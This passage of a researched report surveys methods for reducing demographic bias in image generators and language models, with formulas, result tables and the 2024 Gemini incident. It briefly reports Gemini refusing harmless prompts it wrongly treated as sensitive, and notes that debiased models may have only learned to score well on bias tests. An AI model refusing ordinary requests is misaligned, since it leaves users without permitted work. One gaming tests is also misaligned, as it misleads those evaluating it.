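Random draws also vary. If a user asks for 20 pictures and software chooses the gender in each with a fair coin toss, the number of women will be from 6 to 14 about 96% of the time. Nizam and Davis's system, which lets users declare a target, avoids this variation by using quotas. For *N* pictures and a target share $q_i$, it sends about $q_iN$ prompts that name group *i*. For 20 pictures and equal shares, that is ten prompts for each gender. Quotas need a batch, so requests for one picture at a time still require a random draw unless the software keeps count across requests.

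They tested 30 occupations with 50 pictures each before and after the change, mainly on Realistic Vision, a variant of Stable Diffusion. In high-status occupations, the share of the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Their error measure sums the squared gaps between the actual and target shares of light, medium and dark skin:

$$E = \sum_{i}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Shares of 47%, 26% and 26%, for example, would give an error of about 0.03, so the output was still noticeably uneven. The average error also fell on the three other models tested, most on SDXL Turbo, where it went from 0.147 to 0.013.

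Nizam and Davis ran two other methods on the same occupations, and both made the skew worse. EntiGen, which uses prewritten variations of the prompt, had an error of 0.378, and ITI-GEN, which learns additions to the prompt from reference pictures, had an error of 0.335. Between 77% and 93% of the people in EntiGen's pictures had dark skin, depending on the status of the occupation, far above the target of 33%.

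Words for dark skin affect an image model's output much more than words for light skin, which have hardly any effect. Nizam and Davis blame the captions that the models learn from. People seldom write "light-skinned" under a picture of a doctor, but they mention dark skin more often. This fits what Seshadri and colleagues found about captions and genders that are unusual for an occupation.

The same problem could affect quotas, because they only control how many prompts mention each trait. If the model ignores "with light skin", ten such prompts won't produce ten light-skinned people. The low error suggests that this mattered little here, but a developer would have to check it for each model and trait. Calling the language model adds 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per new prompt. Nizam and Davis didn't test whether the added words also changed clothing, setting or expression, as added words did in OpenAI's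 example of the man in the park.

### Steering the representation instead of the words

Software can also push the model's internal numbers toward a group without changing the prompt. At each denoising step, Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich and colleagues, adds guidance toward one gender to the guidance from the prompt, regardless of how the person would otherwise have looked. In their six example occupations, the gender shares moved into the range they had defined as fair, whether the original skew was toward men or women. The images mostly kept the features that marked the occupation.

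A 2023 result on Stable Diffusion is weak evidence about newer models, but the later comparison by Nizam and Davis found a weakness that probably isn't specific to one model. Fair Diffusion cut the average skin-tone error from 0.129 to 0.086 but raised it from 0.087 to 0.170 for low-status occupations. The original model already drew many dark-skinned people in those jobs, and the added guidance reinforced that tendency, so guidance that corrects the skew for doctors can worsen it for janitors.

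Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, intervene earlier, after the text encoder has turned the prompt into numbers and before the picture starts. They take ten occupations and measure how the numbers change when the prompt gains a word such as "female". The average change is a direction for that trait:

$$v_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[E(\text{prompt}_k + A) - E(\text{prompt}_k)\big]$$

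Here *E* is the text encoder, *A* the trait and *K* the number of occupations. They scale the direction to length 1 and add it to any new prompt with a strength $\alpha$:

$$e_{\text{new}} = E(\text{prompt}) + \alpha\,v_A$$

The strength of the push determines whether a single picture changes gender, while the share of women in a set depends on how often the software picks the "female" direction. In one test on FLUX.1, an open image model, Sambandham and Schön pushed every picture of a carpenter toward "female" and slowly raised the strength. The pictures switched from men to women at a strength of about 0.75. Pictures of nurses pushed toward "male" switched at about 1.5. Pushing every picture in the same direction therefore skips the neutral point, so a developer who wants a balanced set has to alternate directions.

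Three other AI models judged whether the person in each picture looked like a carpenter or a nurse. The resulting coherence score held steady as the gender changed but fell sharply at strengths above 3.

For the main test, the researchers fixed the strength at 1.25 and drew at random from directions that combined gender and race. They generated 100 pictures for each of four occupations that they had not used to compute the directions. An entropy of 1 means equal shares.

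| Model and occupation | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| FLUX.1, nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, mechanic | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, flight attendant | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.66 |

One fixed strength doesn't suit every occupation. Mechanics became almost perfectly balanced with a small loss of coherence, but nurses did not. The entropy of 0.68 for nurses means a split of about 82 to 18, and the 82% were probably women, since a strength of 1.25 is below the point at which nurses had switched.

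Sambandham and Schön acknowledge that because the steering direction applies to the whole prompt, "a team of doctors" could turn into a team of people who all look alike. Rewriting the prompt works better for that request because the new text can describe each doctor separately. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial products don't have.

### Correcting several traits together

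When Sambandham and Schön steered gender alone, the race entropy of firefighters on FLUX.1 fell from 0.17 to 0.08. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to correct eight traits, including age, clothing and body type, one at a time across 26 occupations. Other traits got worse in over 29% of cases.

Their tool BiasConnect estimates this damage in advance. It gives each trait a bias score from 0 (the target distribution) to 1 (completely skewed), simulates correcting one trait, and measures how the scores of the others change:

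$$IS_{xy} = \text{bias of } y \text{ before} - \text{bias of } y \text{ after correcting } x$$

A negative value means that correcting *x* makes *y* worse. For pictures of athletes, the estimate was −0.40 for the effect of varying ethnicity on gender diversity, which fell because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Across the tests, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the results of actual corrections, so they are useful as warnings but don't guarantee the outcome.

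InterMit, their correction method, uses these estimates to choose what to fix first. The user gives each trait a target and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the model draws 90% men for the invented occupation, which is a gender bias of 0.8, and has an age bias of 0.4. The user gives gender a weight of 0.7 and age 0.3.

1. The overall bias is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68.
2. Balancing gender would remove the gender bias. If the model draws women as young, it might also add 0.3 to the age bias. The weighted gain is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.47.
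3. Balancing age would remove the age bias and, let's say, leave gender alone. The weighted gain is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.
4. InterMit picks gender, and the overall bias drops to 0.21.
5. This is below the threshold of 0.35 that Shukla and colleagues used, so the process stops.

The age bias has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, but this still counts as a success because the method weights gender more than twice as heavily as age. InterMit does warn the user when correcting bias on one trait worsens it on another.

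In experiments by Shukla and colleagues, InterMit reached an average bias of 0.33 in 2.38 steps, compared with 0.52 in 3.15 steps for ITI-GEN. The 0.33 mostly reflects the stopping rule, so the more useful result is that ITI-GEN was still well above the threshold after more steps. They also report better picture quality for InterMit. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), which describes InterMit at greater length, cautions that results may vary between sets of prompts.

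InterMit corrects bias by writing a prompt for every combination of the traits it corrects for. Two genders, four races and three age groups already make 24 prompts, so someone who asks for four pictures sees at most a sixth of the combinations.

A model could draw equal numbers of men and women but lack variety within each group, repeating nearly the same man and the same woman. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation Without Compromising Fidelity*, argue that earlier work largely overlooked this problem. They guide the model with varied reference pictures, which raised a measure of demographic diversity 2.47-fold and a measure of general variety 1.45-fold without making the pictures less realistic. The method needs light fine-tuning first, so it isn't purely a change made when the model is used.

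### Standing instructions that ask for fairness

Many newer image generators pass the user's prompt through a language model, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four open models built this way with four that use simpler text encoders. Those with a language model matched their prompts better but produced more skewed output.

Part of the skew came from the built-in system prompt, which tells the language model how to interpret a request and add detail to it. When Park and colleagues converted the internal representation of a neutral prompt back into text, the text often contained gendered words that were not in the prompt. The traits in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time.

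They then tried several changes on prompts that named only an occupation. Skew is scored from 0 to 1 and averaged across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. A higher match score means the pictures fit their prompts better.

| Change | Qwen-Image, skew | Qwen-Image, match | SANA1.5, skew | SANA1.5, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.277 | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| Remove the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.847 | 0.269 |
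| Add a fixed fairness prompt | 0.880 | 0.277 | 0.872 | 0.275 |
| Rewrite the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.293 | 0.862 | 0.308 |
| Write a new system prompt for each request | 0.804 | 0.277 | 0.746 | 0.262 |

The fixed fairness prompt is the easiest change to make, but it increased the skew in both models. A likely reason is that an instruction to be fair adds no randomness, so the language model receives the same words and can produce the same person every time. Rewriting the user's prompt had the same weakness when it turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which names no group.

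The last row is FairPro, Park and colleagues' method. The language model identifies stereotypes that a request might trigger, then writes an instruction against them while keeping any trait the user specified. FairPro generally made the pictures more varied, and generation took 1.05 times the computation for Qwen-Image and 1.23 times for SANA1.5. It also reduced fidelity for SANA1.5, as measured by the match score.

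Even so, the output stayed far from balanced. Over the full set of prompts, FairPro reduced Qwen-Image's gender score from 0.925 to 0.816. Park and colleagues count three genders. If their score is the usual Euclidean distance from equal shares, divided by its maximum, this drop is roughly equivalent to moving from a 95/5 split between two genders to an 87/13 split, and an even split between men and women would still score 0.5.

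The evidence for general fairness prompts is no better for text generators, since Chand and colleagues' experiments included prompt changes and were mostly unsuccessful. For stories about an engineer, choosing the character's gender at random and then requesting it in the prompt gives direct control over how often each gender appears, which an instruction to avoid bias does not. Putting anti-stereotypical examples in the prompt is a separate technique, closer to training on such examples.

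### What OpenAI has documented about its current products

In March 2025, OpenAI did not describe any rewriting of prompts for diversity in GPT-4o's image generator, which is part of the chat model. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It said users could change the defaults through personalization settings or by naming the traits they wanted. Its eventual goal was to tailor images from open-ended prompts to each user's location.

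The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". OpenAI doesn't explain how this process determines what a doctor looks like when the prompt doesn't specify. The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers checks that block harmful prompts and pictures, and it doesn't mention diversity instructions either. OpenAI may still use them, since the exact wording of DALL·E 3's instruction wasn't in its system card.

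In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one user discovered by accident that the software was adding ethnicity to prompts. The user wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether to use it or switch to another model.

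## Training on counter-stereotypical examples

Fine-tuning a model on balanced data can leave much of its original bias in place. If the model has learned a strong association, it may need training data skewed toward counter-stereotypical examples to become neutral.

A simple formula shows why. Let *P* be the share of men before training, *d* their share in the training data, and *w* how far training moves the model toward that data, from 0 to 1. The new share is

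$$S = (1-w)P + wd$$

The invented occupation starts at 90% men. With *w* = 0.5, balanced data reduces this only to 70%, and reaching 50% requires data with 10% men. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to neutralising acidic water, which requires an alkali rather than plain water.

The risk is that *w* grows as training continues. At *w* = 0.8, the same data would leave only 26% men. In this toy model, balanced data could never push the share of men below 50%, but real models are less predictable, and some of Esposito and colleagues' balanced training did overshoot.

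Most research on one-sided training concerns language models, and much of it uses a *stereotype score*. A test called StereoSet pairs sentences such as "A male is considered a dominant person" with the same sentence using "sensitive" in place of "dominant". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical version more likely. A score of 50 counts as neutral, and a lower score means the model more often prefers the anti-stereotype. The score measures preferences between given sentences, so it doesn't measure how many nurses in a model's stories are women.

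### Forgetting stereotypes with BiasUnlearn

Developers use *unlearning* to remove something from a trained model, such as private data, without retraining it from scratch. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to stereotypes. For example, its method, BiasUnlearn, tries to make "nurse" equally likely after "the man worked as a" and "the woman worked as a", rather than erase the word.

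Training combines three losses:

1. The forgetting loss lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences.
2. The retention loss raises the probability of anti-stereotypical sentences, through ordinary training on them.
3. A third loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model.

The forgetting loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If *r* is the new probability of a stereotypical text divided by its old probability, the loss can be written as

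$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

where β is a setting that controls the shape of the curve. At the start *r* is 1. As it falls toward 0, so does the loss, and the push weakens. This makes training more stable than simply maximising the model's error on stereotypes, which can ruin a model quickly. The full loss is

$$L = 0.4\,L_{\text{forget}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{retain}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{unrelated}}$$

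The forgetting loss makes "the woman worked as a nurse" less likely, and the retention loss makes "the woman worked as a doctor" more likely, so both move the model away from the stereotype. Neither loss is at its minimum when the two sentences are equally likely, so the bias can reverse if training goes on long enough.

As one of two safeguards, Liu and colleagues added a small number of anti-stereotypical sentences to the forgetting set. These match the stereotypical sentences except for the critical word, so training has to lower the probability of both versions by changing the same weights, and this conflict slows the reversal.

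The other safeguard is to check the stereotype score for gender, profession, race and religion separately on a small development set. If a score falls below 50, the team swaps the forgetting and retention sets for that type of bias and continues training in the opposite direction.

The table shows stereotype scores on StereoSet and the change in *language score*, which measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to a nonsensical one. BiasEdit is an earlier method that edits a model's weights.

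| Model | Original | BiasUnlearn | Change in language score | BiasEdit | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 50.8 | −0.2 | 53.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 50.6 | −0.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 49.9 | −1.4 | 45.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 51.7 | −0.4 | 45.2 | −26.1 |

BiasUnlearn brought every model within two points of neutral with little damage to its language ability. BiasEdit overshot neutral on the two larger models and damaged their language ability much more.

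The safeguards seem to matter. After 1,000 training steps on GPT-2 Large, the full method had a score of 53.7. Without the anti-stereotypical sentences in the forgetting set, the score fell to 44.7. Without the loss on unrelated text, which keeps the model close to the original, it fell to 43.1, so this loss did at least as much as those sentences to prevent reversal. Removing the retention loss gave a score of 47.6 but cut the language score from 93.0 to 57.7, so the model had largely lost the ability to tell sense from nonsense.

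Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same data with two standard methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences rarely brought the score below 50. Direct preference optimization lowered the score steadily and reversed the bias unless the team controlled the training carefully. The toy formula predicts roughly these results for balanced and one-sided training, respectively.

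The improvement carried over at least partly to written text. Before the training, GPT-4 judged half of the gender-related continuations by the chat version of Llama 3 8B to be biased, compared with a quarter afterwards. In conversations, however, the share fell only from 22% to 21%. Scores on general language tasks barely changed.

The near-perfect scores should be read with some caution because the development set has only 50 items for each type of bias, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points. For a second test, CrowS-Pairs, Liu and colleagues used a different saved version of each model than for StereoSet, because the tests differ so much. The good results on both tests therefore don't show that a single saved version would do well on both.

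The same paper also reports very different results from the two tests after Llama 3 8B was trained with StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences as counterfactual data. The model's gender score fell only from 75.3 to 69.1 on StereoSet, but from 60.3 to 40.1 on CrowS-Pairs. A score of 50 indicates no preference on either test, so a developer using StereoSet would continue debiasing even though the CrowS-Pairs score indicates that the model has already overcorrected.

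### Adjusting the push to the bias

Cheng and colleagues work with models that take a picture and answer questions about it in text. The bias here is in how the model describes people, not in whom it draws. They built a balanced set of 60,000 generated pictures covering 18 social concepts, such as "pleasant", "good student" and "earning money". Their measure is

$$\text{Skew}_{a|c} = \log\frac{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}}{\gamma_{a|c}}$$

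where $\gamma_{a|c}$ is the share of group *a* among the pictures that really show concept *c*, and $\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}$ is its share among the pictures that the model assigns to *c*. Suppose that women make up half of the nurses in a set of pictures but 75% of the people the model identifies as nurses. The skew is then log 1.5, or 0.41, for women and log 0.5, or −0.69, for men.

Every picture has a gender, a race and an age, and gets the skew value that is furthest from zero among the three. Before each round of training, software rebuilds the dataset:

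1. If a picture's skew is positive, the software keeps it with probability 1/(1 + skew).
2. If the skew is zero or negative, the software always keeps the picture.
3. The software also adds up the sizes of the negative values for each combination of group and concept. When the total passes 1, it adds a second copy of the current picture and resets the total to zero.

In the example, the number of pictures of female nurses falls from 100 to about 71, and the number of pictures of male nurses rises from 100 to 150. The method then multiplies each picture's loss by $e^{-\text{Skew}}$, which is 0.67 for women and 2 for men. Pictures of men end up with about 86% of the total training weight, although the original set was balanced.

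The weights depend on the model's own answers, so the correction weakens if the skew shrinks between rounds and changes direction if the bias reverses. This makes it partly self-limiting, unlike training on a fixed set of counter-stereotypical examples.

Cheng and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same balanced pictures. The table shows the largest positive skew for each concept, averaged over all concepts, where 0 would be ideal:

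| Model | Original | Balanced fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Bunny 8B | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

Balanced training cut the share of LLaVA 7B's most over-associated group from about 4.4 times its proper level to 2.2 times, and the counter-stereotype method cut it to 1.8 times. The counter-stereotype method also did better on FairFace, a set of face pictures not used for training. Qwen-VL's bias score there fell from 0.85 to 0.69 with balanced training and to 0.26 with the counter-stereotype method. No score on three general tests of visual question answering fell by more than about half a point.

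This is the clearest evidence here for one-sided training, because both methods started from the same pictures. But it doesn't rule out overshoot. The table reports the largest skew across all groups, so the figure could look just as good if the model stopped over-associating women with nursing and began over-associating men with it.

### Making both versions equally likely

A model can also be trained on pairs of opposite examples, with a loss that penalizes differences in how it processes the two. *KLAAD* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) applies this loss to *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word. In one example, a mother disowns her daughter for being "lesbian" in one version and "straight" in the other, and the original model gives more attention to "lesbian".

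KLAAD's loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{triplet}}$$

The first trains the model equally on both sentences. The second penalises differences between the two sentences' attention patterns in the model's final layer. The third keeps the model's internal representations of the two sentences close together and pushes the representation of a nonsensical third sentence away. None of these rewards the model for preferring the anti-stereotype, so nothing in the method pushes the model past neutral.

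On CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype score of Llama 3.2 3B fell only from 65.5 to 64.5, while Gemma 2 2B improved much more, from 64.6 to 53.3. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 52.6%. But on questions that gave enough information to answer, it fell from 45.2% to 30.7%, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. Gemma apparently became more likely to answer "unknown" whether or not that was right.

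Kim, Lee and Lee argue that KLAAD's weak results are partly due to the stereotype score. The score measures how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in a pair, but not how strongly. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and the anti-stereotype in the other half would get a perfect 50.

They found signs of this in Llama after *synthetic debiasing*, an earlier method of training on counterfactual examples written by ChatGPT. Synthetic debiasing achieved a stereotype score of about 56, much better than KLAAD's. However, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two sentences grew from 4.0 to 6.6, meaning that Llama favoured whichever sentence it preferred about 13 times more strongly than before. KLAAD reduced the gap to 3.8.

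That criticism of the score is a good one, but it defends KLAAD only modestly, because a gap of 3.8 still makes one sentence about 43 times as likely as the other. Some of the gap may also come from some words being more common than others, rather than from bias.

Another method leaves the main model alone and corrects each word as the model writes. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) fine-tune two small models, one on stereotypical sentences and one on anti-stereotypical ones. The main model's probability for each next word then becomes

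$$\tilde{P}(\text{word}) \propto P(\text{word})\left(\frac{P_{\text{anti-biased}}(\text{word})}{P_{\text{biased}}(\text{word})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α sets the strength. Suppose that after "The woman worked as a", the main model finds "nurse" three times as likely as "doctor". The biased model finds it four times as likely, and the anti-biased model finds the two words equally likely. The corrected ratio is 3 × (1/4)^α. It reaches 1 at α = 0.79, and at α = 1 it's 0.75, so "doctor" is already ahead.

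The neutral strength differs for every prompt, but Tong and colleagues had to choose one value. They settled on 1, where the stereotype score came closest to 50 in their tuning. The results show what a single strength does to different kinds of bias:

| Stereotype score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 65.6 → 63.1 | 67.3 → 62.4 |
| Race | 61.4 → 50.1 | 63.9 → 51.4 |
| Religion | 62.6 → 46.9 | 62.8 → 56.1 |

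In GPT-2 Medium, the same setting barely changed gender bias, almost exactly neutralised racial bias and overcorrected religious bias. Llama's score for race was good, but the distance between the model's next-word predictions for different groups nearly tripled. By that measure, the model treated the groups less alike than before.

Training the small models took only about five minutes on roughly 1,000 to 2,000 sentences per type of bias, and a developer can change α later without retraining them.

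Tong and colleagues also ask what the opposite of a stereotype is, a question that affects every method in this section. The opposite of "The woman works as a nurse" could be "The woman works as a doctor" or "The man works as a nurse". Their data used the first, so the correction made "nurse" less likely overall instead of spreading it evenly between women and men. With three or more groups, a stereotype has no single opposite.

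A counter-stereotypical example can carry a stereotype of its own. One of the anti-stereotypical training sentences reads "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". It contradicts the stereotype about who programs but still comments on a woman's looks.

### Opposite statements in the prompt

Users who can't train a model can still put counter-stereotypes in the prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tried this on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Each prompt began with reversed generalisations such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", or the same statements with "most" instead of "all".

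The table gives accuracy on sentences that fit an occupational stereotype, followed by accuracy on sentences that contradict it:

| Model | No statement | "All" | "Most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.4 / 91.5 | 80.5 / 95.4 | 95.4 / 96.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0 / 97.0 | 83.3 / 99.5 | 90.3 / 99.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 98.3 / 87.3 | 86.4 / 81.2 | 93.8 / 91.4 |
| Mistral 7B | not clear | 84.9 / 96.8 | 83.6 / 97.4 |

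(The paper's baseline for Mistral matches Llama 3 8B's in every figure, which is probably a copying error.)

The "all" version of the statement reversed the gap in both Llama models and in Mistral, making them 12 to 16 points less accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that didn't. These sentences have only one grammatically possible answer, so the statement made the models misread clear text. The "most" version had a weaker effect on the Llama models and nearly closed the gap in the smaller one. Falcon's gap stayed in its original direction under both versions, and "all" made it less accurate on both kinds of sentence.

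Llama 3 70B started with the least bias but became more biased. Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much more often a model picked an occupation when the sentence had a male rather than a female pronoun, and averaged the absolute differences. In the "all" condition, this figure fell from 27.8% to 18.1% for Llama 3 8B but rose from 9.9% to 29.0% for the 70B model. An intervention that reduces bias in a strongly biased model can therefore introduce a new bias in a nearly neutral one.

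They also gave Llama 3 8B worked examples instead of general statements. With 100 anti-stereotypical examples spread evenly over occupations, its bias fell from 27.8% to 20.6%. A neutral mix of examples reduced bias slightly more, to 18.3%, but gave lower accuracy. Bias was lowest, at 15.1%, when they used more anti-stereotypical examples for the occupations with the strongest bias, much as Cheng and colleagues' method does in training.

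Even then, the effect was uneven. The same prompt often reversed the bias in sentences with a clear answer, while it only weakened the original stereotype in ambiguous ones.

### Interventions from psychology

Psychologists have long used counter-stereotypical examples to reduce prejudice in people. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five interventions from a training programme that Patricia Devine and co-authors tested in 2012. Each one became a three-step procedure for a language model:

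| Intervention | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Spots the stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Spots the stereotype, imagines someone who defies it and adds details |
| Individuation | Looks at the person instead of the group, gathers facts and adjusts its judgment |
| Perspective-taking | Describes the situation from the person's point of view and uses that in its answer |
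| Positive contact | Describes a good experience with a member of the group and draws on it |

Only counter-stereotypical imaging depends on an example that contradicts the stereotype. To counter the claim that women are too emotional to lead, for instance, the model might describe Jacinda Ardern's calm handling of crises as prime minister of New Zealand.

Raj and colleagues tried three ways of teaching these procedures: showing an example in the prompt, fine-tuning on 500 examples, and having the model revise its own first answer. They compared these with eleven earlier methods, using five bias tests on three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The two versions of revision, with and without fine-tuning, took the top two average ranks on every model, and reasoning scores held up. Fine-tuning alone gave only modest gains. Training on data that covered only gender also reduced bias on other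 traits, by up to 14.8%.

The five interventions performed about equally well. On Llama 3.1 8B, counter-stereotypical imaging and positive contact reduced bias slightly more than the others, but imaging had the lowest reasoning accuracy. Since individuation did nearly as well without counter-stereotypical examples, most of the benefit probably came from making the model reconsider its answer. Raj and colleagues caution that the models may only have become better at producing answers that score well on such tests.

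### When to stop

Training that pushes a model only away from stereotypes moves it through the neutral point, so the result depends on when the developer stops. Absolute distance from neutral is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the bias has reversed. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), training moved the stereotype score of a small model, TinyBERT, from 58.2 to 46.2, where 50 is neutral. The distance from 50 shrank from 8.2 points to 3.8, but the signed deviation went from +8.2 to −3.8. The bias had reversed, and more of the same training would make things worse. Raj and colleagues also score bias by absolute distance, so their results can't show whether any of their models overshot.

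A single stopping point won't suit every occupation either. Suppose a developer trains on data with 10% men for both the invented occupation and another in which the model draws only 60% men. The toy formula gives these shares of men:

| How far training has moved the model (*w*) | Starts at 90% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 20% |

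The less skewed occupation reaches 50% first and has fallen to 35% by the time the other reaches 50%. At *w* = 0.4, one occupation is 8 points too high and the other is 10 points too low, so the average signed deviation is only −1 point.

A safer procedure checks each occupation separately:

1. Choose the target and an acceptable range before training, and measure the signed deviation from that target.
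2. Hold back some prompts. New wordings for the trained occupations show whether the correction works beyond the training text, and occupations outside the training data show whether it has spilled over.
3. Save the model at regular intervals, generate outputs from the held-out prompts and calculate the signed deviation for each occupation.
4. When an occupation enters its range, replace its one-sided examples with examples at the target shares. If it goes past the range, reverse the push, as BiasUnlearn does.
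5. Choose a saved version in which the occupations are within their ranges and the quality of the output has held up.
6. Test that version once more on new prompts, because the version with the best score probably owes some of it to luck.

At 400 outputs per occupation, checking 50 occupations at ten saved versions of the model would take 200,000 outputs. A developer can avoid generating most of these by using small batches early on, when the skew is still obvious, and large ones only near the target.

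## Checking whether correction overrides facts or the user's request

A correction that works on open-ended prompts can still cause errors on others. Some prompts need no correction, because the user has named the group or because who the people were is a matter of historical record. Applying the correction to those prompts as well produces obvious errors, as happened with Google's Gemini in February 2024.

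### The Gemini incident

Google launched the feature at the beginning of that month. It let users of the Gemini chatbot create images, including images of people, with the Imagen 2 model. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

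According to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), social media users began posting pictures on February 21 in which Gemini had drawn the US Founding Fathers and the pope as people of color. Other users complained that they couldn't get a picture of a white man at all, and one found that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate. The next morning, Google announced that it was pausing Gemini's generation of pictures of people.

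Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes on February 23:

1. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't get one.
2. Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

The tuning explains Gemini's inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers. The refusals may explain some of the complaints that Gemini wouldn't depict white men, since Raghavan wrote that Google hadn't wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any particular group.

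Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep reflecting its global user base in its responses to open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. Raghavan said a prompt for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes.

The mistake was to apply a rule meant to give variety where history or the prompt had already fixed the group. All three targets from the invented occupation would fail in the same way if applied to popes. Matching the workforce's 70% men would make three popes in ten women, equal shares would make it five, and the counter-stereotypical target of 30% men would make it seven. Software that first identifies which prompts leave the group open could use any of the three targets for those prompts without changing the gender of popes.

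The incident is therefore good evidence against correction that ignores context, but it doesn't show whether neutral or counter-stereotypical targets are better for a picture of a doctor. It also doesn't show how common the errors were, because Raghavan gave neither a target distribution nor the share of prompts that went wrong.

### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error with DoFaiR, a benchmark of 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a type of participant, and lists the groups that took part and the group that dominated. GPT-4o proposed the events, then labelled the groups using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

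The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the participants, first with a plain prompt and then with two diversity instructions from earlier research. One instruction asked for people from diverse racial or gender groups. The other was a conditional clause, roughly "if all individuals can be" a participant irrespective of race, skin color or gender. Labelling software called FairFace then sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. One of the main scores is

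$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly left out}}{\text{all groups}}$$

Suppose everyone at an event was White, but the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven groups, so it scores 71%, and it shows two groups too many.

The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. Ranges cover the results from the two instructions, and the last column converts the paper's diversity score into a number of groups.

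| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| With "Think step by step" | 62.9–64.8% | 1.5–1.6 |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 60.9–66.1% | 1.5–1.8 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The instructions lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy on race by about eight points and Stable Diffusion's by three to five. The paper's summary reports a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. Most of that increase comes from DALL·E 3's gender results, where the starting divergence was only 5%, so even a moderate rise produces a large percentage. One of the two gender rows used in the average also matches Stable Diffusion's figures exactly, probably because of a copying error.

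The instructions increased diversity in 54.7% of the race cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases. In the other cases where diversity increased, accuracy did not measurably fall, as one would expect if the real participants were mixed.

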